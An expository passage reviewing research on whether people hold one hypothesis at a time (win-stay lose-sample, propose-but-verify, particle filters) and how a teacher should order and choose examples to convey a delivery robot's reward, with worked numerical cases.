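In Experiment 1, 36 children aged four and five and 60 undergraduates saw red and yellow blocks that might light up when they touched. They predicted what would happen when two red blocks touched, when two yellow blocks touched, and when a red block touched a yellow one. Their answers distinguished among 16 possible rules. The experimenter then bumped a red block into a yellow one. Depending on the condition, only the yellow block lit up or both did. Either result was strict evidence, eliminating 12 of the 16 rules. Participants then answered the two questions about same-colored blocks again.

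Fifteen children and 20 adults started with a rule that fitted what they then saw. Only two of these children and three of these adults changed to another rule. Independent sampling predicts that about six of the children (42 percent) and 12 of the adults (62 percent) would change, while strict win-stay, lose-sample predicts that nobody would. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the five who changed had forgotten or stopped paying attention, or thought that the blocks were not perfectly reliable. Both groups' final answers closely matched the posterior, with correlations of .92 for children and .97 for adults.

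This is good evidence against independent sampling, but weaker evidence about how people revise a guess. The demonstration involved blocks of different colors, while the questions afterwards were about blocks of the same color, so participants who repeated their answers had seen nothing new about either question. Someone whose rule had failed could also correct only their prediction for the mixed-color pair and keep the rest of the rule, instead of drawing a new one.

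### When the evidence is noisy

Experiment 2 used the machine from the earlier worked example, which red blocks switch on most often and blue blocks least often. Forty preschoolers and 60 undergraduates learned how often each color switched the machine on, then guessed the color of a white block that had lost its cover. They guessed again after each of four tests of the block. The machine came on once and then stayed off three times for half the children and about half the adults, while for the others it stayed off once and then came on three times.

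Adults' changes of mind fitted win-stay, lose-sample better, but children's fitted independent sampling better. The researchers suspected that children who kept hearing the same question from the same adult took it as a sign that their answer was wrong. In Experiment 3, another 40 preschoolers did the same task with a new adult for each test. Before each change, the departing adult told the child that the next one had never seen the block. These children's answers fitted win-stay, lose-sample better.

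The table shows how well each procedure predicted when people would change their guess, and the log-likelihood of all their guesses under that procedure. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the procedure gave those guesses a higher probability. The researchers fitted the priors and machine rates in both models to each group's answers.

| Participants | Correlation, win-stay, lose-sample | Correlation, independent sampling | Log-likelihood, win-stay, lose-sample | Log-likelihood, independent sampling |
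|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | .81 | .58 | −215 | −251 |
| Children, same questioner | .61 | .61 | −217 | −197 |
| Children, new questioner each time | .79 | .67 | −172 | −200 |

The correlations did not differ statistically significantly in any group. The evidence for win-stay, lose-sample therefore comes from the log-likelihoods, and it counts as very strong by the usual guidelines.

That evidence only compares the two models with each other. Picking among three colors at random would score about −176 for 40 children if the total covers the four guesses made after evidence, and −220 if it also covers the first guess. Both figures assume natural logarithms. So for the children in Experiment 2, win-stay, lose-sample did barely better than random picking, and perhaps worse. For 60 adults, random picking would score −264 or −330, so the adult result is much more convincing.

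Another possible explanation for the reversal in Experiment 3 is that hearing their own guesses repeated encouraged children to keep them. Many children announced their guess as soon as the new adult came in. She then repeated it back before testing the block, adding that they could keep it or change their mind. Either way, a small social change altered how often children revised their guesses, so repeatedly asking people for their beliefs may not measure those beliefs accurately.

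### Do people use the earlier examples?

Four tests are too few to show how much people remember. For both adults and children, models that redrew a guess using only the last one, two or three tests fitted about as well as the model with full memory. Bonawitz's team therefore ran a longer experiment online with 20 adults. The machine came on eight times, stayed off twice and came on twice more. Someone who remembers only the last two tests should abandon red after the two failures, while someone who remembers every test has eight successes to weigh against those failures.

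By the fourth test, more than 90 percent of participants said red, and they continued to do so until the end. The full-memory model's predictions correlated strongly with the group's answers (r = .91), while the two-test model's predictions showed almost no correlation (r = .05). Redrawing from equal probabilities also predicted the answers poorly (r = −.03), but redrawing from the original prior predicted them better (r = .72). These results are hard to reconcile with a learner who looks only at the last two tests.

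The .91 measures only how closely the group's answers tracked the posterior. Independent sampling, a range of full-posterior learners, and the win-stay, lose-sample strategy can all produce that result. The group also departed substantially from the posterior after the two failures, when more than 90 percent, or at least 19 of the 20 people, said red. The team used these participants and 140 others to estimate the starting beliefs as 75 percent green, 17 percent red and 8 percent blue. With those priors and the machine's stated rates, the posterior probability of red is 0.93 after eight successes but only 0.60 after the two failures. If people drew their guesses from that posterior, about 12 of the 20 would say red after the failures, and at least 19 would do so in only about one in 2,000 such experiments.

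People who worked out the posterior and reported the most probable color would have said red throughout, so this result fits that strategy better than it fits sampling. People who had made up their minds and stopped paying attention would also have kept saying red. Participants might also have assumed that the experimenter chose the tests to teach them, which would make each success stronger evidence for red. Bonawitz and colleagues offer that explanation for the adults in Experiment 2, who settled on a color faster than the model predicted.

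### Could people just start from different beliefs?

The main alternative to the sampling hypothesis is that individuals differ because they know different things. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) used a simulation to show that people could produce the results on cakes and poems even if each remembered only two cases, such as the lengths of two poems. When asked how long a poem is if a friend has quoted its fifth line, a simulated person discards any remembered poem with fewer than five lines and reports the shorter of those left. If none is left, the person answers with the number in the question plus 30 percent.

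This simulated crowd's median answers fitted the human medians better than the Bayesian model did on six of eight topics. Its worst failure was a prediction that a 96-year-old would live to about 125, which the researchers fixed by lowering the 30 percent to 3 percent. The simulated answers also varied no more than those of the real participants. On this account, only the crowd as a whole has an accurate picture of the world.

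It is hard to tell from people's predictions about cakes whether they know only two cases or draw two from a rich store of knowledge. Vul and colleagues had the same problem when they asked people to estimate several times the prices of products such as diamond rings. One person's estimates varied much less than estimates from different people. That could mean that each person had a fixed but mistaken belief, or that they kept reusing the same few remembered prices.

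Studies that ask the same person twice favor the second explanation. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and asked again immediately or two weeks later. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone, and averaging helped more when the answers were two weeks apart. Someone with a fixed belief would make the same error both times, so averaging wouldn't help. Later work found that people with less working memory gave less similar answers, as expected if the similarity comes from remembering the first answer.

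So people probably draw guesses when they estimate a quantity from memory. But those studies can't show how a guess changes when evidence arrives, because participants learned nothing between the two questions. The block experiments do show this, but the rival explanation is harder to dismiss in their case.

Suppose each participant is a full-posterior learner with their own prior who reports the guess they find most probable. If examples only rule out guesses, without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain, these participants would keep their guess until an example contradicted it. Participants in Experiment 1 showed the same persistence.

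A group's favorite guesses can also match the posterior when each person weighs every hypothesis. Suppose each person's prior for a hypothesis is proportional to the group's prior for it divided by a random number, drawn from an exponential distribution separately for each person and hypothesis. Then, by a standard property of the exponential distribution, the share of people in a large group who favor a given hypothesis equals the group's posterior for it after any evidence, strict or noisy. So even if all 300 viewers of the mud robot weighed all three rewards, they could split into 120 on Balanced and 180 on Mud-averse, with nobody abandoning a guess that fitted.

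Real priors need not vary in exactly this way. But *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* compared two kinds of sampler, and evidence favoring win-stay, lose-sample over independent sampling doesn't rule out learners of this third kind. Noisy evidence is one way to distinguish them from people who hold one guess at a time. When the machine comes on, someone who favors red should become more confident in red if they weigh every color. Under the version of win-stay, lose-sample that the researchers tested, that person still redraws their guess one time in six, because red blocks switch the machine on only five times in six. A full-posterior learner also has a ranking of the answers they didn't give, while a one-guess learner has to find an alternative when the guess fails.

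### One meaning at a time

Word-learning experiments directly test whether people know about the alternatives to their current guess. In a typical experiment, adults hear invented words such as "mipen" while they look at pictures of several objects. No single trial reveals which object a word names, but the right object appears every time they hear the word, while the others change. People learn many of the words. Researchers originally explained this by saying that people gradually strengthen links between each word and all the objects that appear with it.

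*Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) argues that people learn a word by choosing one meaning, checking it the next time they hear the word, and choosing another if it fails. The learner it describes remembers less than win-stay, lose-sample requires, since it keeps neither the rejected alternatives nor the scenes in which they appeared.

Some of the best support comes from an earlier study by Medina and colleagues (2011), in which adults watched muted videos of parents talking to toddlers. An invented word marked the moment when the parent said a particular real word, and participants guessed what that word was. After a wrong guess, they were right about the next video for the same word 11 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for people who had seen no earlier video. Even when 65 percent of viewers had guessed correctly from a video, those who had guessed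 wrongly did no better on the next one than people seeing their first video for that word. If they had kept a list of plausible meanings, the right one should often have been on it. But they may never have noticed the right object, a weakness of the videos that Trueswell and colleagues acknowledge.

Trueswell's team then ran three experiments with simple pictures, which make what people see easier to control. They recorded eye movements as well as choices, since people might look at an object they half remember even if they don't choose it. They found no sign in either measure that people remembered alternatives.

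Experiments by other researchers suggest that people remember several possible meanings of a word to different degrees. A review by Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, describes an experiment that retrained people on words they had failed to learn, mixed with entirely new words. People learned the old words better, so they must have retained something about them despite having performed at chance. In another experiment, people who clicked on the correct object also looked more at wrong objects that had often appeared with the word than at wrong objects that had not.

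Roembke and colleagues conclude that a mixed account fits best, in which people gradually build up associations while explicit guesses direct their attention. How much people rely on each may depend on how ambiguous the scenes are, how many words they are learning and how much time they have. The evidence about age is conflicting. Some studies find that young children keep only one meaning per word, while other work suggests that gradual learning is more common in children than in adults.

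Researchers still disagree about whether people hold one guess at a time. Berens, Horst and Bird (2018) favored the single-guess account in *Cross-Situational Learning Is Supported by Propose-but-Verify Hypothesis Testing*. Zeng (2026) tests the same account in a student thesis, *Verb Selectivity as Informative Context*, and still describes the mechanism as unsettled.

If the mixed account holds for robots, a viewer could base every prediction on Mud-averse and still faintly remember that Balanced also fitted the short detour. When the robot later crosses the mud to avoid a long detour, that memory would help them find the right reward, whereas a learner who remembered only the current guess would have to start again.

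### From blocks and words to robots

Participants in the noisy block experiments knew every hypothesis in advance. The white block was red, green or blue, and they had seen how often each color worked. Someone watching a delivery robot has to come up with the possibility that it is weighing mud against distance, and the two weights could have any values. With so many candidates, it is even less plausible that people keep a probability for each. But it is also less plausible that a new guess is a fair draw from the posterior, because people can choose only among rewards they think of.

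A motion can also be ambiguous after someone has noticed it. *Seeking Meaning* (Chen, Zhang and Yu, 2025) studies how adults learn verbs from short videos. It separates finding the event that a verb refers to from working out which aspect of the event the verb describes, such as turning or twisting. Similarly, someone who notices a robot's detour still has to decide whether the robot was avoiding the mud, the noise of a nearby road or the people standing there.

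It is also harder to tell when a guess about a robot's reward has failed. If someone thinks the block is red and the machine stays off, they can see at once that this counts against red. But if they think the robot always avoids mud and then see it drive through some, they have to work out whether a dry route existed. People who get this wrong may keep a guess that the example contradicts, or drop one that it supports. In an experiment, keeping a contradicted guess would look like unusually strong attachment to it, even if the person was willing to change their mind.

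Memory probably also matters more when people watch a robot. In Experiments 2 and 3, cards showing every test result stayed on the table while the children answered, and the adults' slides stayed on the screen, so participants could look at the evidence again when they reconsidered. People watching a robot can't look back at its earlier trips unless the teacher provides a record of them.

The type of question may also change the result. Vul and colleagues limit their claim to choices and decisions about what is likely to be true. They think people combine many possibilities when making graded judgments, such as how likely one thing is to cause another. They also think people often come close to the Bayesian ideal in simple tasks of perception and movement. Predicting whether a robot will go left or right is a choice, while rating how much mud lowers its reward is a graded judgment. The same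 viewer might therefore seem to hold one guess about the reward when predicting and to weigh many when rating.

Despite these differences, a teacher can reasonably expect people to keep a guess that seems to work and to disagree about which guess that is. Both expectations hold whether people draw their guesses at random or start from different beliefs. It is much less certain that people whose guess fails will choose a new reward with probability proportional to its posterior probability. The best evidence for that comes from people who chose among a few simple possibilities and, in most of the noisy tests, could still see every earlier result.

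## Should a teacher choose different examples for a one-guess learner?

A teacher who has to fix the examples in advance can often use the same ones for one-guess and full-posterior learners. If people's guesses match the posterior, as proved earlier for win-stay, lose-sample, the share of people who hold the true reward equals the probability a full-posterior learner gives it. So among sets of the same size, the one that gives the true reward the highest posterior probability also leads the most people to guess it. This is an inference from the proof, not an experimental finding, and it requires the proof's conditions, including that people draw new guesses using all the evidence.

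In the mud robot example, showing only the short detour leads 120 of 300 viewers to guess Balanced, compared with about 86 for only the long detour. A teacher with time for one example should still show the short detour.

The same reasoning applies to a standard account of human teaching. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) credits Shafto and colleagues with the idea that teachers choose examples to maximize the learner's posterior belief in the right hypothesis, rather than to show what is typical. The reasoning also applies to some programs for teaching robot rewards. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses a particle filter in which each particle is one belief a person might hold about the reward. Narayan used such a filter to generate one fixed series of examples for all participants, aimed at mistakes that learners were likely to share. The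 program would choose the same series whether the particles represented one person's uncertainty or a crowd of people with one guess each.

### How many examples are enough?

The best set of a given size may be the same for both kinds of learner, but one kind may need a larger set. Suppose two rewards start at even odds, and each example is three times as likely under the true reward as under the other. Each example then multiplies the odds on the true reward by three.

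| Examples seen | Odds on the true reward | Posterior, and share of one-guess learners who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |

A *picker* is a learner who keeps the full posterior and acts on the most probable reward. After one example, every picker is right, but a quarter of the one-guess learners are still wrong. Getting at least 95 percent of the one-guess learners to the true reward requires odds of at least 19 to 1, which takes three examples. Getting 99 percent of them there takes five.

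Unfavorable starting odds delay both groups. If the odds of the true reward start at 1 to 9, pickers face a tie after two examples and are right after three, while the one-guess group passes 95 percent correct after five. In both cases, the one-guess group needs two more examples than the pickers. A teacher who stops as soon as the true reward becomes the most likely therefore stops too early for one-guess learners.

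Pickers don't always learn faster, though. After either mud example alone, the most probable reward is a wrong one, so a teacher with time for only one of them can't lead any picker to the true reward. The short detour would still lead 120 of the 300 one-guess learners to the true reward.

We don't know which count applies to people. In the long block experiment described earlier, people's answers looked more like picking than sampling. If viewers of a robot behave the same way, the counts for one-guess learners will often be higher than necessary. But stopping two examples early may leave a quarter of the audience with the wrong guess about the reward, which is a worse result than losing a little time on two unnecessary examples.

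### When some mistakes are worse than others

A teacher who only maximizes the number of people who guess right treats all wrong guesses alike. Someone who weighs several possible rewards can hedge against the dangerous ones, but a one-guess learner acts on a single reward. The teacher should therefore consider what each wrong guess would lead people to do.

Suppose gardeners work in the muddy patch that the delivery robot sometimes crosses. On half the days the dry detour is two steps longer, so the robot goes around. On the other half it is four steps longer, so the robot drives through the mud. A gardener loses 1 point for stepping aside and 10 for being hit.

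A gardener who knows the true reward steps aside only on the four-step days. One who believes Shortest also steps aside on the two-step days, which wastes 1 point. One who believes Mud-averse never steps aside and gets hit on the four-step days, which costs 9 points more than stepping aside. Over one day of each kind, the average extra cost for one-guess gardeners is

(posterior of Shortest × 1) + (posterior of Mud-averse × 9).

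This is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 after the short detour and 0.714 × 1, or about 0.71, after the long detour. The teacher should show the long detour first, even though fewer gardeners hold the true reward after seeing it.

A full-posterior gardener should see the short detour first. She then thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the robot will drive through the mud on a four-step day. She would lose 4 points on average by staying put, so she steps aside, just as she would if she knew the true reward. If she sees the long detour instead, she thinks the robot will probably cross the mud on two-step days too, so she wastes a point stepping aside.

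| First example | Probability of the true reward | Extra cost, one-guess gardener | Extra cost, full-posterior gardener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | 0.40 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 |

The harm values are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on a large difference between them. For one-guess gardeners, the long detour is the better first example once believing Mud-averse does about 1.2 times as much harm as believing Shortest. The choice doesn't matter if the teacher can show both examples, since together they rule out both wrong rewards.

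The better first example also depends on how many guesses people consider when they might get hurt. Suppose a gardener draws several guesses from the posterior and steps aside if any of them predicts that the robot will come through. With four guesses, the long detour is still the better first example, but with five, the short detour is slightly better. Vul and colleagues argue that people should think of more possibilities when more is at stake. If people really do this, harm weighting would be less necessary in dangerous situations. A teacher who isn't sure that they do should rule out the dangerous guess first.

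### Teaching a crowd that switches guesses

An early teaching method used this kind of weighting for learners who hold one guess. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, wanted to train paid online workers to label images, for example as butterflies or moths. In their model, a version of win-stay, lose-sample, a worker redraws a labeling rule whenever the current one mislabels one of the teacher's images. The worker is less likely to draw a rule that mislabeled earlier images, especially if it mislabeled them with high confidence.

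The teacher's program, called STRICT, picks images one at a time. For each candidate image, it multiplies the weight each wrong rule would lose by the share of images that rule mislabels, then adds up the results. It picks the image with the highest total. In the gardening example, harm takes the place of the error rate, so STRICT would score the short detour 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the long detour 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, and it would show the long detour.

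Singla and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of images that gets the expected error below a chosen limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. STRICT avoids this difficulty by using weights that it doesn't rescale to add up to 1. That makes the total *submodular*, meaning that an image adds less the more images the teacher has already chosen. The researchers can then guarantee that STRICT uses at most log(1/(pε)) times as many images as the smallest set that meets a stricter target, where p is the prior probability of the true rule and ε is the error the teacher will accept.

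The shortcut of using unscaled weights can change which example STRICT chooses. With those weights, STRICT would switch to the long detour only when believing Mud-averse was more than 1.67 times as harmful as believing Shortest. With the exact calculation, it would switch at about 1.2 times.

The link between the guarantee and the model of the worker also contains a mistake. The researchers claim that the chance of a worker holding a rule always equals that rule's posterior probability. Suppose half the workers hold the true rule and half hold a wrong one, and the next image has a likelihood of 1/3 under the wrong rule. The posterior on the true rule rises to 3/4. But in the model, everyone whose rule failed redraws, and 3/4 of them get the true rule, so 7/8 of all workers hold it. The two figures would agree if workers kept a failed rule one time in three, as noisy win-stay, lose-sample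 requires. They also agree if workers never return to a rule that has failed. Otherwise, the guarantee applies to the posterior and only approximately to the workers in the model.

Singla's team tested STRICT on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They compared it with choosing images at random and with SetCover, a method that assumes workers permanently reject any rule that mislabels an image.

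| Task | Workers | STRICT against no teaching | STRICT against SetCover | STRICT against random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented insect species | 780 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | p = 0.01 | better, no test reported | better, no test reported |
| An endangered woodpecker | 520 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.07 |

Teaching clearly helped, but the evidence that STRICT chose better images than the other methods is less firm. The researchers compared group averages, pairing groups that had seen the same number of images. The 780 workers in the insect task were in 13 groups of 60. That fits one untaught group and four lengths of teaching for each method, so each comparison probably rests on four pairs of groups. SetCover also started choosing images at random after wrongly marking the rule as learned.

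These results support allowing for learners who don't reject a rule completely after one contradiction, but they don't show that the workers held one rule at a time. STRICT's choices depend only on the unscaled posterior, so it would pick the same images for workers who weighed every rule. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) still uses the model for learners who see images without explanations.

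### When people forget earlier examples

The posterior is a poor guide to what a group believes if people have forgotten part of the evidence. For example, if the viewers who draw new guesses using only the latest example see the short detour and then the long one, about 129 of the 300 end up guessing Shortest and only 171 the true reward.

The teacher could instead show a single trip past two muddy patches. The robot goes around the first, which takes two extra steps, and drives through the second, where going around would take four. Only Balanced predicts both choices. Anyone whose guess fails can find the true reward from that one trip, so all 300 viewers end up on Balanced. Combining the examples helps a forgetful learner a great deal, at least if the longer trip is still easy to follow, but it doesn't help a learner with perfect memory.

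*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) proves a related result for artificial learners. A "lazy teacher" simulates a copy of the learner that never forgets, chooses examples that would teach the copy, and shows them to the real learner. If the real learner forgets, its error never becomes small enough, however well the examples would teach the copy. A teacher that checks the learner's current guess can still teach it quickly.

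*Unlearn What You Have Learned* (2018) studies how to choose examples for a learner that forgets. The learner gives older examples exponentially less influence, while the teacher remembers every example and tries to bring the learner's current estimate as close as possible to the target. That estimate can differ from what a learner with perfect memory would believe, because an example that was useful ten rounds ago may now have almost no influence. Both papers show that ignoring forgetting can ruin a teaching plan, but their learners adjust numerical weights, so the results don't show how fast people forget a robot's detours.

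### Examples that are hard to keep apart

People can also have trouble using examples they have stored in memory. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) studied people who learned to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. In their model, learners store every example but recall only some when judging a new line, and they are more likely to recall examples similar to it. A capacity setting controls how reliably they follow the evidence. If the evidence favors "long" by 1.2 to 1, the low-capacity learner says "long" about 71 percent of the time, while the high-capacity learner almost always does.

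The researchers set the low capacity by fitting the model to people's answers in an earlier experiment and made the high capacity ten times larger. They then had a computer search for the 20 training lines that would lead to the fewest errors on 60 test lines. Some lengths could belong to either category, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6 percent of the time.

| Training lines | Predicted error, low capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
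|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly on both sides | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Two clumps close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

Lines close to the boundary show a high-capacity learner exactly where the boundary is, but a low-capacity learner confuses them because seeing a short line also brings slightly longer ones to mind.

Patil and colleagues trained 600 people online, each on one of the four sets. People did better with the far clumps or the evenly spread lines than with the random lines or the near clumps. They did significantly worse with the near clumps than with the random lines, as the low-capacity model predicts and contrary to the high-capacity model. They did so even though feedback was sometimes inconsistent for the random lines and always consistent for the near clumps.

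This is strong evidence that an ideal set for a perfect learner can be a bad one for people. It is weaker evidence for the set that the low-capacity model recommends, because people did about equally well with the far clumps and the evenly spread lines. A teacher who assumed high capacity and happened to choose the evenly spread lines would have taught people about as well. The cause of the confusion is also uncertain. When the researchers showed two of the near lines side by side, 97 percent of participants could tell which was longer. But during training the lines appeared one at a time in random positions, so some people may have misjudged the lengths when they first saw them, as well as confusing them in memory.

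Patil's learners also differ from one-guess learners because they store examples instead of holding a rule. Their answers vary because they recall different examples each time. The experiment therefore shows that limits on recall matter, but not that people stick to one hypothesis.

The mud robot's two-step and four-step detours resemble the near clumps. A robot with the Balanced reward would be indifferent at three steps, so a viewer who miscounts by a step or two could misread either example. Under the forgiving likelihood, the two examples give Balanced a probability of 0.64. Replacing the four-step detour with a six-step one raises this to 0.68, because crossing the mud is then a much clearer choice for a Balanced robot. Using a nine-step detour instead lowers it to 0.51, because even a Mud-averse robot would gain only one point by going around. Under the strict likelihood, all three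 pairs make Balanced certain, so a teacher who assumes perfect learners has no reason to prefer the six-step detour.

### Allowing for misjudged examples

*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) develops a general theory of this problem. It studies learners who sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a hypothesis. If such learners discard every hypothesis that seems to fail, one mistake can permanently eliminate the right one. The paper therefore also considers a "prudent" learner, who chooses the hypothesis that seems to fit the most examples.

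In the simplest case there are two hypotheses, and either of two examples would teach a perfect learner which one is true. The real learner misjudges the first example 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time, independently for each hypothesis. To succeed with one example, the learner must see that it fits the true hypothesis and not the other. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the first example and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the second, but a teacher who ignores errors has no reason to prefer the first. Showing both examples raises the chance to 0.89.

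Extra examples can hurt a prudent learner even if the error rates are below one-half and the same for every hypothesis, contrary to what Telle and colleagues conclude. If their case is changed slightly so that the learner misjudges the second example 49 percent of the time, showing both examples gives a success rate of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for showing the first one alone. The prudent learner counts both examples equally, so the nearly useless one can cancel out the clear one. A learner who gave more weight to clear examples would avoid this.

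The theory also relaxes the goal of teaching. The learner only has to reach, with high enough probability, a hypothesis that agrees with the right one in enough cases. The researchers separate learners who only have to name the hypothesis from those who must also apply it, with the same risk of error as before. Passengers and pedestrians are in the second group. The robot can still surprise someone who knows that mud is worth three steps but miscounts the steps in a detour.

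So far, the evidence for this theory comes from a language model. Telle's team asked GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to minimal, which of five primes divided a given number. They also measured how often it made mistakes when checking each prime on its own. For numbers where it made few checking mistakes, its error rate on the main question was always below 10 percent, while for others it was often above 50 percent. This task required hardly any learning, since the model only had to test five known possibilities. When the researchers used pairs of numbers that made the search harder, checking mistakes still predicted failure, but less closely.

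A robot teacher could make the equivalent measurement by asking people, before any teaching, what a robot with a stated reward would do in each situation. It could then leave out the situations that people often get wrong, even if those situations would be the most informative examples for a perfect learner.

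## Does the order of examples matter?

For viewers who follow win-stay, lose-sample with full memory, the order of examples doesn't change the chance that they end up with the true reward. It does change the guesses they pass through, because the first example determines which guess they bring to the next one.

Under the strict likelihood, when the 300 viewers of the mud robot see the short detour and then the long one, 120 hold Balanced after the first example and all 300 do after the second. If they see the long detour first, the 90 people who hold Mud-averse redraw. About 64 of them get Shortest and 26 get Balanced, which brings the group to 214 on Shortest and 86 on Balanced. The short detour then moves all 214 to Balanced.

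| Order | Right at the start | Right after one example | Right after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour, then long | 60 | 120 | 300 |
| Long detour, then short | 60 | 86 | 300 |

The same thing happens with noisy evidence. Under the forgiving likelihood, about 87 viewers hold Balanced after seeing only the short detour and about 69 after seeing only the long one, but 193 hold it after seeing both, in either order. The posterior depends on the product of the likelihoods, which is the same in any order. The group's guesses match the posterior after every example, so the order matters only for viewers who might leave before the end.

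This result assumes that viewers see no meaning in the order itself. In the noisy block experiment, the first test pointed to a different color from the other three. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* suggests that some adults may have thought the experimenter was trying to mislead them, which would have moved them to the other color faster. Viewers who suspect that someone reprogrammed the robot between two trips would also be right to give the later trip more weight.

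With those exceptions, if people who saw the same examples in different orders end up with different beliefs, that is evidence that they are not using win-stay, lose-sample with full memory. Several experiments have found such differences, which have more than one plausible cause.

### Losing the right reward early

Someone who keeps only a few guesses can lose the true reward by chance, as in the earlier three-guess case, before seeing the example that would have singled it out. Even models that keep very few guesses seem to describe some human learning. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, found that a single-particle particle filter described people's answers well in several existing studies of category learning.

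Suppose each of the 300 viewers holds two guesses, drawn independently from the prior. Then 108 of them hold Balanced. Of these, 60 also hold Shortest, 36 also hold Mud-averse, and 12 hold Balanced twice. After each example, viewers drop any guess that fails and draw two new ones at random from what remains.

If the short detour comes first, the 60 people who also hold Shortest drop it and are left with Balanced. For the 36 who also hold Mud-averse, both guesses fit. When they redraw, they get Mud-averse twice one time in four, so nine of them lose Balanced. If the long detour comes first, those 36 people all keep Balanced, but 15 of the 60 who also hold Shortest lose it. After both examples, 99 people hold Balanced, the true reward, if the short detour came first, and 93 if the long detour did, so the teacher does slightly better by starting with the example that rules out the most common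 wrong guess.

Starting with uninformative examples does much more damage. Suppose the teacher first shows three trips over dry ground, which fit all three rewards equally well. On each trip, anyone holding two different guesses may lose one. By the time the short detour appears, 42 of the 108 people have lost Balanced, and only about 65 hold it after both mud examples. If the dry trips come last, they do no harm, because everyone who still has Balanced holds two copies.

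No order of examples can help the other 192 viewers unless they come up with new guesses, because Balanced was never among theirs. If viewers could draw new guesses from the full posterior once all of theirs had failed, all 300 would finish on Balanced in any order. Under the strict likelihood, these 192 at least find out that they need a new guess, but someone with two copies of Shortest keeps them under the forgiving likelihood, no matter how badly Shortest fits.

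### When early evidence counts more, and when late evidence does

Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects*, used simulations to find out which features of a particle filter make order matter. They took their task from a 2001 experiment by Dennis and Ahn. Participants saw 80 cases showing whether someone had eaten a certain plant and whether an allergic reaction followed. Half of the cases suggested that the plant caused the reaction and half that it prevented it, so the full set showed no relationship.

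Participants then rated the plant from −100 (prevents the reaction) to 100 (causes it). The average was 17.7 when the causing half came first and −5.5 when the preventing half came first, so early evidence counted more. Collins and Shanks (2002) used the same cases but asked for a rating after every ten. Late evidence then counted more, with an average of 58.4 when the causing half came last and −23.3 when the preventing half did.

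Abbott and Griffiths ran four kinds of filter on these cases, with between 1 and 1,000 guesses.

| What the simulated learner does with its guesses | Order effect |
|---|---|
| Reweights them but never redraws | none |
| Redraws after every case | early evidence counts more |
| Redraws only when a few guesses hold most of the weight | early evidence counts more if the set is small |
| Does the same, then makes small random changes to the new guesses | late evidence can count more |

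Order matters in these simulations because viewers redraw their guesses, not simply because they hold few of them. If the two-guess viewers of the mud robot kept a running weight for each guess instead of redrawing, order wouldn't matter for them either.

To reproduce the human ratings, Abbott and Griffiths gave the learner a stronger initial expectation that the plant causes the reaction. For the version with frequent questions, they also had it redraw and vary its guesses after every tenth case, on the theory that a question makes people think again. A particle filter can therefore produce both patterns, but this is weak evidence that people learn this way, because the researchers chose the settings to suit each experiment. People who give a rating every ten cases might instead be rating only the cases since the last question. Either way, a teacher who asks questions between examples may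 change which examples have the most influence.

### Sentences that lead readers astray

People can lose the right interpretation of a sentence as they read it. Levy, Reali and Griffiths give an example in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*: "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." Readers usually take "brought" as the main verb and get stuck at "tripped", but the sentence is about a woman who tripped after someone brought her the sandwich.

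They built a particle filter that reads one word at a time, with each particle holding one partial analysis of the sentence. With 1,000 particles, the probability of the correct analysis rose from about 0.05 after "kitchen" to 0.63 after "tripped". With 20 particles, 83 percent of the simulated readers had a workable analysis at "kitchen", but only 17 percent had one at "tripped".

The model could also explain why readers find it harder to recover from a misreading the longer it lasts. "Tom heard the gossip about the neighbors wasn't true" is harder to read than the same sentence without "about the neighbors", even though those words do little to support the wrong reading. In a particle filter, each extra word is another chance to lose the right analysis, just as each dry trip is another chance to lose Balanced.

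Researchers still use this account. *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that the word probabilities of large language models generally predict reading times well but underestimate the difficulty when a sentence violates the structure readers expect. It considers particle filters as an alternative because they represent competing interpretations explicitly. Readers redraw their interpretations within fractions of a second, if at all, so we can't use this research to estimate how quickly people watching a robot drop a guess about its reward that still fits what they have seen.

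A later example can repair an early mistake if people generate new guesses. Suppose the robot avoids a path that is both muddy and noisy, and then avoids one that is only noisy. A sensible viewer becomes less sure that the robot's reward penalizes mud. People reliably make this kind of correction in experiments where two signals together predict an outcome and then one of them predicts it alone. Daw and Courville reproduced it in a simulated group of learners who each held a single estimate. The correction depended on learners being able to draw new estimates, and those who had credited the wrong signal were the most likely to do so because they were the most surprised.

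### The most informative scene first

People learning words do much better when the clearest scene comes first. Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, tested this with the muted videos of parents and toddlers described earlier. They first had 37 adults watch a selection of 288 videos and guess the word that a beep had replaced. At least half of the viewers guessed the right word for only 7 percent of the videos, and fewer than a third did so for 90 percent.

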